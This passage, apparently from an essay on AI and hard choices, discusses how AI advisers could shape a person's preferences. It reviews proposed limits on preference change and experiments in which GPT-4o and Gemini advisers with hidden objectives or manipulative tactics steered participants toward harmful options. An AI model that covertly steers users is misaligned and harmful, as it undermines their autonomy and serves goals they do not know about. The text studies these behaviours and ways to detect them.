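For Nora, the system would report a hard choice and show her what each job offers. Suppose she commits to research. If she previously allowed every mixture of her two weightings, we can represent her commitment as ruling out any mixture that gives the first weighting a share of one half or less. Research then also ranks above the teaching post, which scores 7 and 5, on every remaining mixture. She could not rank those two jobs before and may not have considered the comparison, so the system should ask whether she accepts this ranking before it stops showing her teaching jobs.

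A more serious problem arises while Nora is deciding, because the AI has to describe both jobs and could do so in a way that leads her to commit to the hospital. Her commitment would be real, and the system would be right to record it. Handing the choice back therefore prevents the AI from deciding without her, but it does not protect her formative autonomy, because the AI can still shape how she decides.

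Chang accepts that the framework would make AI slower and prevent it from being fully autonomous in areas with many hard choices. Wang objects that people cannot always step in, since a self-driving car cannot ask its passenger about every difficult trade-off. This objection hardly applies to career choices like Nora's, because she has time to answer.

### Limits on changing preferences

Kanwal and Tran's proposal covers the conversation itself. They treat a person's preferences as something an AI changes over time and suggest five limits on those changes. The table applies the limits to an AI that sends Nora true but one-sided stories about patients until she drops her first weighting.

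| Limit | What it requires | Would it stop the stories? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, commitments and values do not conflict too much | No, they probably conflict less |
| Reflective endorsement | She accepts the result when she looks back on it | No, she now prefers the hospital |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close enough to where they would have gone under a baseline | It depends on the baseline and the limit |
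| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind her preferences do not become less accurate | Not if her beliefs stay accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI preserves her options while her preferences are unclear | Probably |

Inner coherence has the same weakness as the structural test. Byrnes notes a weakness in reflective endorsement too, since a brainwashed person would be happy in hindsight about the brainwashing.

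Bounded influence looks more promising. If $\theta_t$ stands for Nora's preferences at time $t$, Kanwal and Tran measure an AI's influence by comparing her expected preferences under its policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ measures distance. The AI must keep this distance below a limit at each step and keep the total within a budget.

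But a small change can determine which career someone chooses. Suppose Nora has already narrowed the first weighting's share to between 45% and 55%. An AI could make her prefer the hospital by getting her to rule out shares of 50% or more. The midpoint of her range would move only from 50% to 47.5%, which might be well within the limit.

The formula also compares averages. Suppose an AI tossed a coin and then talked Nora firmly into one weighting or the other. The expected share of the first weighting would be 50%, the same as under a baseline that left her evenly balanced, so the measured influence would be zero. But the AI would have settled her values for her whichever way the coin landed. Measuring the distance for each possible conversation before averaging would fix this. Armstrong's partial remedies have a similar limitation, since Armstrong says that at best they would make an AI's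 influence random instead of directed at a goal.

Empowerment under uncertainty comes closest to what Nora needs, because it treats her unsettled values as a reason for restraint. But Kanwal and Tran do not give a formula for it, and taking a job closes off some of her options. They also acknowledge that we need further value judgements to decide which changes in preference count as improvements.

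Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that people may need to stay involved however capable AI becomes, because some goals take shape only as a person responds to drafts and alternatives. Someone might first give quality and cost equal weight, then care more about quality after seeing that the options cost nearly the same. Nora could ask an AI to describe a week in each job and find that one weighting no longer seems right. But Fourati and colleagues also note that adding an option can make an intermediate one look more attractive. An AI that selects what Nora sees can therefore influence the values she forms, even if she makes every judgment herself.

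### Experiments with AI advisers

Good evidence shows that AI can steer people's decisions, but little of it concerns options they cannot rank. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers based on GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. One adviser tried to help the user. Another secretly aimed to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

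| Adviser | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The differences in harmful moves between the neutral adviser and the other two have effect sizes of 0.64 to 0.68 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden objective, but the reported effect size fits the figures in the table. The list of tactics made little difference to how many people moved. Most participants found the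 manipulative advisers helpful.

Sabour and colleagues designed one option in each scenario to suit the user's stated needs and three to cause harm, such as a product over the user's budget. A participant who moved to a harmful option was therefore making a mistake by the standards of the scenario. Nora would not be making that kind of mistake if an AI steered her into the hospital post.

A much larger set of experiments resembles her situation more closely. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favored one side. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive people or invent information.

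In the health studies, participants compared two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. Someone could easily be unable to rank them. The model instructed to manipulate changed more people's minds about which supplement they favored than the cards or the model without that instruction did. But neither version of the model had a significant effect on whether participants gave up money for a trial or asked to consult a health adviser. Among people who were neutral or already leaning the model's way, the version without the instruction strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did.

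In the finance studies, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. However, participants were trying to earn the most over five years by dividing money between a safe fund and a risky one. Someone who found this difficult might simply have been unsure which fund would do better.

Akbulut and colleagues measured preferences on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. A person could choose 50 because she was indifferent, lacked information or could not rank the options, and the researchers did not offer small improvements to tell these reasons apart. They also found that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not reliably predict success. In the policy studies, the model used such techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% otherwise, but it changed people's views about equally often in both cases.

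Other researchers are testing ways to protect users. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compares warnings in conversations where 10 of the AI's 28 turns contain scripted manipulation, and counts how often people choose the option the AI favors. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that reveals manipulation, and measures how far users' beliefs shift. These measures can detect steering, but they cannot show whether someone acted against a preference or chose between options they could not rank.

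Researchers could study gaps in people's preferences directly by first using the sweetening test to find options that people cannot rank. An AI could then argue for one of those options, chosen at random, and the researchers could repeat the test to see whether the AI had given people a new preference or had only influenced their choice.
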